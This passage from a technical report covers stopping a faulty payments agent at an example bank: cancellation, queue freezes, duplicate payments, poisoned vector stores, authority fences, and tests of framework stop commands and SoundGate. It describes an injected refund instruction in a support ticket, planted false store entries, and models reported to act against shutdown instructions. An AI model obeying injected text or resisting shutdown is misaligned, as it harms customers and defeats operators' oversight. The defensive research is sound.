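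Repeating a cancel request is safe, since several requests have the same effect as one, but the reply to a repeat can be hard to interpret. "Task not found" may mean that the other agent cancelled or finished the task and then deleted its record, or that the task ID is wrong. The A2A Protocol also advises agents to give the same reply for a task that doesn't exist and one that the caller has no right to see, because different replies could reveal confidential information. An operator with the wrong permissions could therefore get the same reply as one whose cancellation had worked.

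Firms also need to try these requests before an emergency. *Cancel Agent Task*, a document from Agno, which makes software for building agents, warns that Agno's automatically generated description of the cancel operation omits the request body, and that a request with an empty body is invalid. PolicyLayer classes a tool for cancelling A2A tasks as destructive and recommends hiding it from agents. That would prevent a faulty agent from cancelling useful work, but a bank that did this would have to give its operators another way to cancel tasks.

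### Stopping a queue at either end

"Freezing" a queue can mean stopping its producers, the programs that add jobs, or pausing its consumers, the programs that process them. Operators can also purge the queue, which deletes the jobs in it. These actions have very different effects on the bank's release queue, where the agent is the producer.

| Action on the release queue | The 90 waiting payments | The 5 payments in flight | The agent's new approvals |
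|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the producer | The consumer sends them | The consumer sends them | Do not reach the queue |
| Pause the consumer after its current jobs | Stay in the queue | The consumer sends them | Join the queue, 20 a minute |
| Kill the consumer | Stay in the queue | Some may go out | Join the queue, 20 a minute |
| Purge the queue | Disappear from the queue | Some may go out | Join the queue, and the consumer sends them |

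If the operators paused only the consumer, the release queue would hold 390 payments worth £1.56 million after 15 minutes. None of that money would have left the bank, but staff would have to check every payment before restarting. Purging the queue leaves both the agent and the consumer running. If the operators must empty the queue, they should first pause the consumer and copy the payments elsewhere, so that staff still have a list to check.

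### Jobs that a consumer has already taken

Amazon Simple Queue Service (SQS) is a queue system that AWS hosts. AWS's *Basic Amazon SQS architecture* explains that when a consumer takes a job, SQS keeps it in the queue but stops offering it to other consumers for a period called the visibility timeout. The consumer is supposed to finish the job and delete it within that period. If it doesn't, the job becomes available again. The default timeout is 30 seconds, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*.

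Suppose the bank's release queue runs on SQS and the operators kill the consumer while it is handling the five payments. It may have sent some of them to Faster Payments but not yet deleted their jobs. SQS doesn't record which payments were sent, so 30 seconds later all five jobs are available again. A consumer at the bank's second site could take them at once, or the original consumer could take them when it restarts. If the original consumer had already sent all five payments, the bank would pay out the £20,000 twice.

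The operators can avoid this by telling the consumer to finish its current jobs and take no more, but then the five payments go out, including any that the agent got wrong. AWS's *Configuring visibility timeouts in Amazon SQS* explains that a longer visibility timeout also reduces the risk of duplicates, because it gives a slow consumer time to finish before another can take the job. If the consumer is dead, a longer timeout only keeps the job hidden for longer, and an operator who counted the available jobs in the meantime would miss it.

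Some queue systems instead tie each job to the consumer's connection and offer it to another consumer as soon as the connection closes. With such a system, the second site might send the five payments again within moments of the kill.

The same thing can happen at the intake queue, where the orchestrator is the consumer. If the operators kill the orchestrator after the agent has approved a payment but before the orchestrator has deleted the task, the task will return to the queue. After the restart, the agent will correct and approve the same payment again, and the release queue will contain it twice.

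### Delayed jobs, failed jobs and jobs that expire

A producer can add a job with a delay, so that consumers can't take it until the delay ends. SQS allows delays of up to 15 minutes, according to *queue attributes*, a chapter from the technical publisher Packt. If the operators stopped the producers and saw an empty queue five minutes later, more jobs could still appear over the next ten minutes. Pausing the consumers also keeps these delayed jobs from being processed.

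Jobs scheduled further ahead usually come from a separate program called a scheduler, which is another producer and keeps adding jobs while the consumers are frozen. A scheduler that adds an hourly job to recheck unresolved payments would add six identical jobs during a six-hour freeze, and the agent would run all six on restart.

Tasks can also leave a queue that the operators think is safe. AWS lets customers set up a dead-letter queue, a second queue for tasks that have failed a set number of times. If the operators blocked the agent's tools but left the intake queue running, the agent would take each task, fail and return it. With a limit of three attempts per task and the usual rate of 20 attempts a minute, all 1,500 tasks would end up in the dead-letter queue in 3 hours and 45 minutes. It could take much less time, because refused calls tend to return quickly. The tasks would survive,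 but staff would have to separate them from tasks that had failed for other reasons and put them back.

SQS also deletes any message that has been in a queue longer than the queue's retention period, which is four days by default. Suppose the operators freeze both queues at 5 p.m. on the Thursday before Easter and the bank reopens on Tuesday morning. By 5 p.m. on Easter Monday, SQS will have deleted all 1,590 jobs that were waiting when the freeze began. The customers' instructions may still exist in the bank's payment software, but staff would have to work out which ones the agent hadn't dealt with. The bank can extend the retention period to as long as 14 days, and the operators should check the setting as soon as they expect a long freeze.

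### Preventing payments from going out twice

A queue can deliver a job twice even if nobody has frozen it. AWS doesn't guarantee against this for standard SQS queues, which deliver each message at least once. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request. When the agent approves a payment, the bank's software creates a key and stores it with the job. The consumer includes the key when it sends the payment to the bank's payment API. If the same key arrives again, the API returns the result of the first request instead of making a second payment.

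The software must create the key only once, because the API would treat every attempt as a new payment if the consumer made a new key each time. Request identifiers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are unsuitable for the same reason. Under the latest version of MCP (2026), a broken connection loses the request in progress, and the orchestrator must send it again with a new identifier. If the server had already approved the payment when the connection broke, it could not detect the repeat from the identifier. A2A gives each message an identifier that an agent may use to detect duplicates, but it doesn't require agents to do so.

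Receivers store keys for a limited time, called the deduplication window, which may be shorter than the freeze. Suppose the payment API stores keys for 24 hours, and the operators kill the consumer at 6 p.m. on Friday and restart it 62 hours later, at 8 a.m. on Monday. By then, the API has deleted the keys of the five payments in flight. If the consumer had already sent those payments on Friday, it would send them again with the same keys, and the API would accept them. The bank could store keys for longer than any job can stay in a queue. Otherwise, staff need to compare the queue with the payments the bank has sent before they restart the consumer.

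The manual fallback can cause duplicates that keys don't catch. If the operators freeze the intake queue for four hours, the payments desk can repair 720 of the queued payments by hand, worth £2.88 million. If staff work from a copy of the list, the original tasks remain in the queue, and the agent will repair the same payments when it restarts. The desk's payments would have different keys, or none, so the payment API would treat them as separate requests. Staff therefore need to remove each task from the frozen queue as they complete it, or use the task's existing key.

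### Payments and orders that are out of date

A job that was correct when it entered a queue can be out of date by the time it runs. Some payment systems close at the end of the day, so a payment held past the cut-off will arrive late, and the customer may owe a penalty or miss a house purchase. A cross-border payment may rely on an exchange rate that the bank offered for only a few minutes. The problem is worse for a broker, because an order an agent prepared at 9 a.m. could execute at 1 p.m. at a price the client would no longer accept.

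Customers' circumstances can also change while a queue is frozen. Someone who had £5,000 when the agent approved a £4,000 payment may have only £1,000 when the queue consumer restarts. A supplier still waiting for a payment may have persuaded the customer to send it again another way. The bank may also have frozen the account for suspected fraud.

Retention periods don't protect against outdated jobs, because SQS deletes jobs by age, whether or not they are still valid. A bank can instead give each job its own expiry time and have the consumer check it, along with the balance and the account's status, just before sending the payment. Jobs that fail the check should go to the payments desk. The consumer should also start slowly, because a backlog can itself become an incident, as it did at the Royal Bank of Scotland after its batch processing failed in 2012.

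### Making a vector store read-only or closing it

Operators can make a vector store read-only, so that programs can search it but can't add or change entries. This prevents the agent from saving its mistakes there and anyone from planting more false text. Kovrr lists this among the standard containment steps it expects a competent team to complete within minutes, though it cites no test or incident to support that. False entries already in the store remain available to the payments agent and everyone else.

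Closing the store to reading as well prevents programs from using false entries and stops confidential text from leaking through searches. If the store can tell users apart, the operators could close it only to the payments agent. The fraud team could then keep using it, but someone should warn them that some entries may be false.

The operators need to make the change at the store itself. If they only removed the search function from the agent's configuration, a second copy of the agent could keep searching. They also need to know how the orchestrator handles a failed search. Some orchestrators would abandon the task, while others would call the model without the similar cases, and the model might then guess a sort code it would otherwise have copied from a good example.

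Locking the vector store doesn't remove copies of its contents. A running task still has the retrieved entries in its text, and the orchestrator will send them to the model again at the next step. Software may also keep recent search results in a cache, and the second site may have a full copy of the store. The operators have to clear the caches, end or restart the running tasks, and lock the second copy.

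### Returning to a clean version

Before anyone deletes a suspect entry, investigators need a snapshot of the store, which is a complete copy at one moment, with the author and time of each entry if the store records them. The snapshot contains the false text, but to find out which payments that text affected, investigators also need the orchestrator's log of what each search returned.

Restarting the agent doesn't change what is in the vector store. The model begins each new task without memory of the last one, but the orchestrator searches the same store, finds the same entry and gives it to the model again. This can happen without an attacker. Kovrr lists several possible causes of an incident, including a retrieved document that redirected the agent, overly broad permissions and ambiguous instructions.

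Deleting the original entry may not be enough if the agent also writes to the store. Suppose the payments agent saves each correction as a new case for future searches. A false entry arrives at 9 a.m., and operators lock the store at 10 a.m. In that hour the agent may have added 1,200 cases, and some will repeat the error. If staff delete only the first entry, the agent can still find the wrong sort code in the cases it wrote.

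The safer course is to return the whole store to a version from before 9 a.m. This also removes the agent's good cases and anything the fraud team added during that hour, so staff would have to check those entries and put them back. If the bank only takes a snapshot at midnight, they would have nine more hours of entries to check. The latest snapshots may also contain a false entry, if it was in the store for weeks before a search retrieved it. Staff can test a restored version by keeping the agent's correction and approval tools blocked, giving it some of the payments it got wrong, and checking whether it recommends the same sort codes again.

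## What theory says is needed to know that a system has stopped

Each of these actions gives the operators some sign that it worked. The issuer confirms that it has revoked the agent's token, a server acknowledges a cancel request, and the orchestrator disappears from the list of running programs. At the example bank, all three signs could be accurate while the consumer kept sending the 90 payments on the release queue.

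Zhu and Wang, in a September 2026 preprint, say that operators can call an agent stopped only once they have established that the authority they withdrew can no longer produce an effect. A bank, for example, would need to know that no further payment will go out on the agent's approval, but other programs could keep running.

### Why each sign of success falls short

Revoking a token invalidates one credential. The agent may already have used that token to obtain others, such as a narrower token for a second agent that does part of the work. The OAuth revocation standard covers the token named in the request, so a credential derived from it may stay valid.

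The end of a process proves only that one program has stopped, and a program may still be running after its cancellation has been acknowledged. In both cases, timers, callbacks or tasks that the agent has already passed to other systems may still run.

Zhu and Wang illustrate the problem with a worker that gets its authority from two separate sources. At the bank, that worker is the consumer, whose service account is legitimately used under the agent's authority and, separately, under the payments desk's. Suppose the agent approves a £4,000 payment to the wrong account and the approval reaches the release queue. The operators then cancel the agent's task, revoke its token and shut down the orchestrator. All three actions succeed, but the consumer still sends the £4,000 a moment later.

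Revoking the service account would also cut off the desk, which has a right to use it. But if the operators leave the account active for the desk, the agent's payment would go out under that same right. A correct stop has to refuse anything that depends on the agent's approval while keeping the account working for the desk.

### Why empty queues and idle programs prove little

An operator who checks each part of the system in turn can wrongly conclude that it has stopped. At 10:00:00 the operator sees that the release queue is empty. At 10:00:01 the agent approves its last payment, which goes onto the release queue. At 10:00:02 the operator finds the agent idle and its intake queue empty. Both observations were correct when made, but a payment is waiting in the release queue.

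This is an old problem in computer science. Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) studied work that starts on one machine and spreads as each machine hands subtasks to others. In their solution, every message obliges its receiver to return one signal to the sender. Each machine keeps two counts: C, the signals it still owes, and D, the signals that others owe it. A machine can return a signal only under this condition:

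```
C > 1,  or  C = 1 and D = 0
```

A machine therefore holds back its last signal until every machine it gave work to has answered. That signal must go to the machine whose message first set it working. Suppose an orchestrator sends one message to a tool server, which sends three messages to run the three steps of a composite tool. The server then has C = 1 and D = 3, so it can't answer the orchestrator until all three steps have answered. If the program behind one step passes work to a fourth program, that step can't answer until the fourth program has.

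Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the starting machine's count returns to zero soon after all the work has ended, and never before. The proof requires every machine to follow the rule and to send a finite number of messages. Agent protocols don't follow the rule. A server should not answer a cancelled MCP call, so an orchestrator using this scheme would wait for a signal that never came.

Simply comparing totals is also unreliable. Mattern (1987), in *Algorithms for distributed termination detection*, analysed systems where messages can take any finite time to arrive and can arrive out of order, and where no one can see the whole system at one instant. Suppose the operator reads the sender's count as 90 payments. The sender then sends a 91st, which overtakes the 90th, so the receiver's count, read a second later, is also 90. The totals match, but the 90th payment is still on its way. Mattern's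 algorithms also count messages, but they allow for counts taken at different moments.

These methods detect when work has finished on its own. That is not enough for an emergency stop, because every program can be idle while a job authorized to send money is still scheduled for Monday morning.

### Retiring the authority and fencing the commit points

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that combines this kind of accounting with a barrier at each commit point. They assume that the bank has already written a manifest, which lists every system, message channel and commit point that the agent's authority can reach.

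1. **Retire the authority.** The bank keeps a ledger in which each grant of authority has a version number. Suppose the agent works under version 7. The shutdown order retires version 7 and moves the counter to 8, without granting version 8 to anyone. The same indivisible transaction fixes the manifest and the list of messages already in transit.
2. **Stop new grants.** From that moment, the issuer refuses to create, extend or pass on any right under version 7. Payments that the agent has already approved can still go out.
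3. **Install a fence at every commit point.** A fence is a check that refuses any action whose authority the operators have withdrawn. At the bank, it would sit in the last program before the Faster Payments central infrastructure.
4. **Account for each message in transit.** Every message has its own identifier and needs exactly one recorded outcome: the receiver accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that some system enforces.
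5. **Move shared work to its other source of authority.** The service account can continue under the desk's grant, provided that the grant is current and sufficient without the agent's.

Steps 1 and 3 take effect at different times because no bank can update all its systems at once. Some payments will reach the commit point after the operators have retired version 7 but before the fence is up. The protocol sorts payments by their order in the payment system's own log, so nobody has to compare the ledger's clock with the payment system's. The bank issues a receipt for each payment that comes before the fence in that log, naming the payment and the authority behind it, and the fence blocks any payment that comes after.

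Suppose the five payments in flight go out before the fence is in place, and the fence refuses the 90 on the release queue. The bank then needs five receipts and 90 refusals, which together account for £380,000. If it has only 94 records, it must find the missing payment. Because the protocol matches identifiers rather than totals, a duplicate record of one payment can't hide the loss of another.

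The fence can do this only if each payment includes a record of who approved it. If the consumer presents only the shared service account, the fence cannot distinguish the agent's payments from the desk's, so it can only block all of them or none. A bank would have to add that record to its payment software well before any emergency.

Step 5 also has strict conditions. After a fresh check, the ledger must replace the old authority with the new one in a single transaction, and the work itself must stay unchanged. If only the agent approved a payment, it has no second source of authority, even if someone on the desk could have approved it, and staff would have to approve it afresh. If the bank's rules require approval from both the agent and a manager, the manager's approval alone isn't enough.

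The protocol also assumes that nothing can send a new message under version 7 once the operators have retired it. The example bank's gateway breaks this assumption if it verifies tokens by itself, because the agent could put up to 1,200 more approvals on the release queue before its token expired. A fence would still refuse those payments, but they would not be on the list from step 1, so the bank could not complete the accounting. The bank would need a gateway that checks the ledger on every call.

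### Stopped, not stopped and cannot tell

At the end, each system on the manifest signs a statement of what it has closed, and a separate program combines the statements into one of three verdicts.

The verdict is "stopped" only if the evidence shows that every fence is in place, every message has an outcome, and all continuing work has another valid source of authority. The verdict is "not stopped" if the evidence shows a specific open path, such as a payment still on its way to a system without a fence, however much other evidence is missing. In all other cases, such as when a system doesn't respond or two records contradict each other, the verdict is "cannot tell".

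Zhu and Wang argue that silence, however long, doesn't show that a system has stopped, although operators under pressure will want to add a fourth rule that it does. They compare two situations. In one, an outside service has no work left. In the other, it holds a delayed callback that will make a payment tomorrow. If the bank can't inspect or block the service's work, it sees the same silence in both, so it has no way to conclude that the service has stopped in the first situation without wrongly concluding the same in the second. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the delay has no known limit.

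Token expiry differs from a timeout because a system enforces it. When a 60-minute token expires, a gateway that checks expiry refuses it, even if the agent keeps trying to use it. The bank can count this as evidence of a stop if it trusts the clock, knows how far clocks may differ, and has dealt with any credentials the agent obtained or jobs it started with the token.

The bank can therefore never conclude that an outside service has stopped if the service offers no query, fence, enforced expiry or final receipt. A supplier's agent investigating a missing payment may be such a service. The bank can still limit the agent by refusing its calls at the bank's own gateway. This blocks payments that have to go back through the bank, but not emails the agent sends directly to the customer.

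Under a rule this strict, if one system stays unreachable, the verdict stays at "cannot tell" indefinitely, and managers have to decide whether to restart the bank's other services without the certificate. Even after a verdict of "stopped", the bank still has to recover the five payments that went out before the fence and pay the customers whose payments the fence refused.

### Tests of late effects and fences

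Zhu and Wang tested their protocol with 17 scripted cases on a local program. In the central cases, a separate process reported that it had scheduled an effect. The test program then sent a cancel request, and the process acknowledged the request before attempting the effect. Because the order was the same each time, differences in timing could not explain the results.

The late effect got through in both cases with only a cancellation and in the one case where the program retired the authority but installed no fence. In two cases with a fence, the program refused the effect. It also refused it after a restart and when a second process was working from an out-of-date copy of the ledger. Two cases with a missing fence or an opaque service correctly ended in "cannot tell".

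All 17 cases came out as the researchers had specified in advance. A second program, which they wrote separately, agreed with every result and detected all 44 records that they had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that the software follows the protocol. But it is little evidence of what would happen at a bank, because the effects were only entries in a local file and no outside provider took part. With one or two runs of each kind, the test also can't show how often late effects occur.

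Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, ran related experiments on real software, including NATS and Kafka, which carry messages between programs, and Kubernetes, which manages containers. He paused a piece of work that the software had already authorised, withdrew the permission or cleared the queue, waited for the software to report success, and then released the work.

| Software and action | Late effects after reported success | Late effects with the repair | Repair |
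|---|---|---|---|
| NATS, purge a queue | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Wait for work already handed out |
| Kafka, withdraw permission to write | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Block new requests and wait for earlier ones |
| Kubernetes, withdraw permission to create a record | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Check the permission again before saving |

In the NATS case, the software could report no stored or pending messages while a program that had already received a message was about to publish its result. Purging the bank's release queue would likewise miss the five payments in flight.

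The repairs for NATS and Kafka let work in progress finish and delay the report of success until it has. With a fence like this, the five payments would still go out, but the operators would receive confirmation only afterwards. The Kubernetes repair refuses the late work, which is what a bank would usually want for a wrong payment. SoundGate, a fence for agent frameworks that a later section covers, also acts outside the agent.

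Santos-Grueiro deliberately paused the work and chose the cases for their variety, so the perfect scores show that late effects can happen, not that they usually do. His first model of Kafka treated the withdrawal as complete once every Kafka server had applied it. He then found that a request that had already passed the permission check could still write its data. The model's reasoning was correct, but the model ended before the commit point. A bank could make the same mistake by fencing the gateway but not the consumer.

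### Withdrawing one delegation without cutting off the rest

When agents pass work to other agents, operators also need to work out which agents should lose access. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) represents each delegation as an arrow from one program to another. A program keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. If operators remove an arrow, any program that had such a chain before the removal but has none afterwards should lose its authority.

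Suppose the bank authorises the payments agent and the payments desk, and both of them authorise the consumer. The agent has also delegated an investigation to a supplier's agent. The operators withdraw the bank's grant to the payments agent:

```
reachable before:   payments agent, desk, consumer, supplier's agent
reachable after:    desk, consumer
lose authority:     payments agent, supplier's agent
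```

A simpler method is to revoke everything downstream of the payments agent, but that would include the consumer, so the desk could no longer send payments. Another is to revoke only what appears in the bank's own records, which would miss the supplier's agent.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on delegations they recorded from workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had a second source of authority, their method always kept that agent running, while downstream revocation always cut it off. Downstream revocation chose exactly the right set of agents in 35.7% of all 1,960 withdrawals. Revocation within one organisation did so in 49% and failed in all 880 cases where an agent at another organisation should have lost access.

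The 320 to 0 result follows almost directly from the definitions, so it mainly confirms that the software works. How often real systems share agents matters more to a bank. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow diagrams from 28 published LangGraph applications, and 31 of the diagrams contained a component with more than one parent. That suggests sharing is common, although the applications were public projects, not banks' systems.

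Their work also shows that software can miss an agent when operators revoke several grants at once. Suppose the operators suspect the desk's login as well as the agent, and withdraw both arrows that lead to the consumer. Software that considers each withdrawal separately finds each time that the consumer still has the other arrow, so it leaves the consumer with access, even though the two withdrawals together should cut it off. The software has to remove all the arrows first and then check who still has access. In about 21% of almost 40,000 sets of withdrawals on randomly generated diagrams, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have lost access.

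The method assumes that either source of authority is enough on its own. Banks often require two people to approve a large payment, which would need a different rule. Liu and colleagues also do not specify how notice of a withdrawal reaches each system, so the delays from cached and self-contained tokens remain.

The method also does not deal with work already under way. It would correctly let the consumer keep the authority it has through the desk, and the consumer would then send the agent's 90 payments. The bank needs both a rule for which programs keep their access and a fence that refuses payments approved under the old authority.

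### What an incomplete list still buys

All of these guarantees depend on a complete list of the systems involved, and many banks would struggle to write one. It would have to include every derived token, scheduled job, back-up site and supplier's agent, and it would go out of date whenever a developer added a tool.

An unknown system is a more harmful gap in the bank's list than a listed system with no fence. When only the fence is missing, the verdict is "cannot tell" and the operators know where to look, but when nobody knows about the system, the verdict can wrongly be "stopped". Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that his checks can't find a path missing from both the evidence and the model, and Zhu and Wang exclude such paths from their proof. At the example bank, the forgotten path might be the second site, which could still send the 90 payments after every listed system had closed properly.

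The bank can reduce this risk by starting its list at the commit points and working backwards. An agent's authority can spread through hundreds of tokens, tasks and messages, but payments leave a bank through only a few connections. If both sites send through the same connection to Faster Payments, one fence there stops the second consumer even though nobody remembered it. Zhu and Wang's proof likewise requires the fences together to lie across every path to an effect. This works less well for emails and leaked data, which can leave by many more routes.

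A partial list can also prove that an agent has not stopped, if it shows even one live path, and it narrows the search. If the bank has outcomes for 80 of the 95 payments, staff have 15 left to trace, worth £60,000. The bank should tell its managers and customers only what the list supports. It may be able to prove that no payment the agent approved can now leave through Faster Payments, even when it cannot prove that the agent has stopped.

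## What controlled tests of stop commands found

Many developers build an orchestrator with an agent framework, a software kit that runs an agent's steps. These frameworks have commands to pause the agent for a person's approval, cancel its work or end it after a time limit. In July 2026, Khan's *Stop Means Stop* tested those commands in six open-source frameworks. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported that the work was cancelled.

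### Four things an operator expects

Khan worked out from the frameworks' documentation and the names of the commands what an operator would expect of them:

1. **Approval.** While the agent waits for a person's decision, no action that needs approval takes effect.
2. **Rejection.** An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. **Resumption.** When the agent continues after a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
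4. **Cancellation or timeout.** Once the framework reports that the work has stopped, none of its actions takes effect.

No supplier formally guarantees all this. Khan claims that operators would reasonably expect the software to do more than it does, and leaves it to the developers to decide which gaps are bugs.

For the main tests, Khan wrote small programs with fixed steps instead of using an AI model, whose unpredictable choices could have affected the outcome. Each action added a line to a log at its commit point, so the log showed whether the action took effect before or after the stop. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure and got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

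| Failure | LangGraph (Python) | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI | LangGraph.js |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parallel action runs during the approval pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No gate to test | Yes |
| Rejection comes too late to stop it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No gate to test | Yes |
| An action repeats on resumption | Yes | No | No | No | Not tested | Yes |
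| An action takes effect after cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An action takes effect after a reported timeout | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but the report comes late | Yes |

### A payment that takes effect during the pause

Suppose the bank changes its payments agent so that a manager must approve each corrected sort code. In one step, the orchestrator starts two branches, one that asks the manager about the correction and one that calls "approve payment". The framework pauses the first branch, but the second continues and puts the £4,000 payment on the release queue. By the time the manager rejects the correction, the queue's consumer may have sent the money.

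This happened in all five frameworks that have an approval gate. CrewAI requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test.

A manager who responded faster couldn't stop the parallel action, because it finishes before the framework sends the request for a decision. In one demonstration, a LangGraph workflow sent a real web request to a local server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Khan also varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action went through in all 20 runs at each length.

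What matters is where the action sits in the workflow. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate, and recorded which actions ran during the pause:

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

If the bank knows the steps in advance, it can easily fix this problem by making "approve payment" wait for the manager's gate instead of running alongside it. That order is harder to guarantee when the model chooses the tools, because it can request several in one reply and the framework may run them in parallel.

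### Payments that go out twice or too late

If a single step sends a £4,000 payment and then asks a manager to approve a letter to the customer, LangGraph reruns the whole step once the manager approves, which sends the payment again. LangGraph's documentation warns about this. The frameworks from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoided it by saving completed work. An idempotency key would also prevent the second payment if the repeated step reused the same key.

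Cancellation often fails because of how a developer wrote the tool. A call to a slow payment system may run on a worker thread, which runs alongside the main program. When an operator cancels the agent's work, the main program stops waiting and reports the cancellation, but the thread still makes the payment. This happened in all five Python frameworks. In three of them, Khan also tested a version of the action that the framework could interrupt, and it stopped properly. In LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, the action completed even in that version. A "cancel" button doesn't show the operator which kind of tool is running.

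If a payment goes out after a timeout is reported, staff may think the payment failed and send it again. OpenAI's kit prevents one form of this by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had finished, so an operator would wait past the deadline and the payment would still go out.

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that work can resume after a crash. Temporal didn't repeat the action when work resumed, but parallel actions still ran during a pause, and some took effect after a cancellation or timeout. This is consistent with its documentation. Cancellation worked when the action regularly reported its progress, because Temporal delivers the cancel notice in reply to those reports. A bank could require its slow payment tools to send such reports.

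Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, applied a 30-item checklist to Crewroom, a program he had built to run agents. Crewroom had passed an earlier test that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but it failed the checklist's multi-part item for a stop that holds everywhere. This is limited evidence, because Joshi assessed only his own program and there was no second rater.

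### How often live models trigger the failure

The tests without a model show that a parallel action can get past an approval pause, but they don't measure how often a model would request such an action. Khan therefore gave several models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted the replies that combined a consequential action with harmless lookups. GPT-4o combined them in 14% of the runs in which it requested the action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Llama 3.3 almost never did so through one access service, but it did in 8% of runs through another, and in 90% of runs on one clean-up task.

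Khan then took three tasks that tended to trigger the failure and connected four models to LangGraph:

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

The action went through every time a model combined the requests. Khan expected this because the test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the action on another. If a bank instead put the payment itself behind the approval gate, the random workflows suggest that LangGraph would hold it.

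The 18% total is therefore not the failure rate a bank should expect. Khan examined 71 replies that requested consequential actions in customer-service tasks from an outside benchmark, and none also included a harmless lookup. But GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such replies. When Khan gave it jobs that needed two separate actions, such as publishing software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and emailing the customer is a job of that kind. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

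An attacker can make a model more likely to combine a refund request with lookups. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and ran four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. All 121 refunds took effect during the pause.

Khan also found 13 public reports from developers who had run into related failures. Some described work that restarted or continued after cancellation. None described an action that took effect while a person was still deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's own tests.

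### SoundGate, a gate outside the framework

In some tests, models acted against an instruction to shut down, which is a reason to enforce the stop outside the agent. Khan's findings are another reason, because the framework's own stop commands failed even when no model was involved.

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that has to release each action before it takes effect. The developer adds a short wrapper to every tool. Before acting, the wrapper sends SoundGate an identifier for the agent's current run, an idempotency key and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then makes these checks in order:

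```
1. Has an operator cancelled this run?     yes -> refuse
2. Has this action already gone ahead?     yes -> refuse as a duplicate
3. Has a person already rejected it?       yes -> refuse
4. Does it need a person's approval?       yes -> hold until the decision
5. Otherwise                                   -> release
```

If the framework paused only one branch, SoundGate would hold the other branch's £4,000 payment at check 4. If the framework repeated a step, check 2 would catch the second payment. If a worker thread survived a cancellation, check 1 would refuse its payment, provided the software had also sent the cancellation to SoundGate.

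When Khan routed the actions from the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none took effect during the pause. SoundGate also prevented the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. To see whether it obstructed legitimate work, Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks with automatic approval, and all 20 changes the agent submitted went ahead. SoundGate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change and a maximum of 3.3 milliseconds.

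A bank would probably want the mode that saves each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase a cancellation. This typically takes 7 to 11 milliseconds. The example agent approves one payment every three seconds, so even 11 milliseconds would add less than 0.4% to the time per payment.

### The condition that every action passes through the gate

SoundGate can't stop an action that bypasses it. The wrapper takes only 22 lines of Python, but the bank has to find every tool that needs one. Khan therefore tested operating-system rules that prevent a tool's program from connecting to anything except SoundGate. Under those rules, a tool that a developer forgot to wrap produces an error instead of making a payment unnoticed. The rules work on Linux. A bank would need other rules for tools that act by writing files or passing data to another program on the same machine.

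Like any fence, SoundGate would have to cover the consumer as well as "approve payment", or a cancellation wouldn't stop the 90 payments on the release queue. The consumer would need to make a second request to SoundGate just before sending each payment, using the identifier of the run that approved it. This request would need a new key, because SoundGate would reject the approval's key as a duplicate.

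SoundGate cancels one run at a time. If the orchestrator starts a new run for each payment, the operators need a list of all the runs and a way to prevent new ones. A wrapper also refuses to act when it can't reach SoundGate, so if the desk's payments went through SoundGate, a failure there would stop them too. Khan built a version with three copies of SoundGate, and after one deliberate crash another copy took over within 1.9 seconds. All three copies ran on a single machine, so the test didn't show whether SoundGate would survive the loss of a data centre.

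Even this small program had serious bugs during development. In one version, a payment waiting for approval could go ahead if the agent resubmitted it with the approval requirement turned off. The original request stayed on the waiting list, so approving it later could release the payment a second time. Khan found the bug with automated checks and fixed it. Khan also used mathematical proofs to check a model of SoundGate's decision rules, but the proofs don't cover the network, the operating system or a badly written wrapper.

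Khan, an independent researcher, both designed the tests and built the repair. The work is a preprint, and its code and logs are available. In most tests, the action that got through wrote a line to a local log rather than calling a payment system. The results apply to particular versions, which developers may since have changed. Khan also couldn't test closed services that run agents on a cloud provider's machines, so a bank that uses one would have to test it separately.

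### Stopping the source after others have read its output

By the time operators stop a faulty agent, its wrong information may already have reached other agents. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested ways to contain such a fault. Their own system, Airlock, records which agent read what. After an alert, it traces the faulty output to every agent that used it, directly or through others. They cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, covered in the next section, as an example of how far a fault can spread.

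One of their tests used a smart home. A planning agent wrote a schedule with a false entry, and an assistant read it and stored it in memory. The assistant answered a request every two seconds and switched a desk lamp in response to 30% of them. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices without using the schedule. The researchers raised an alert either before the assistant read the schedule or 15 seconds after it began answering requests.

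The table gives the averages over five runs after the late alert, with a rough equivalent of each control at the example bank.

| Control | Equivalent at the bank | Wrong lamp commands per run | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
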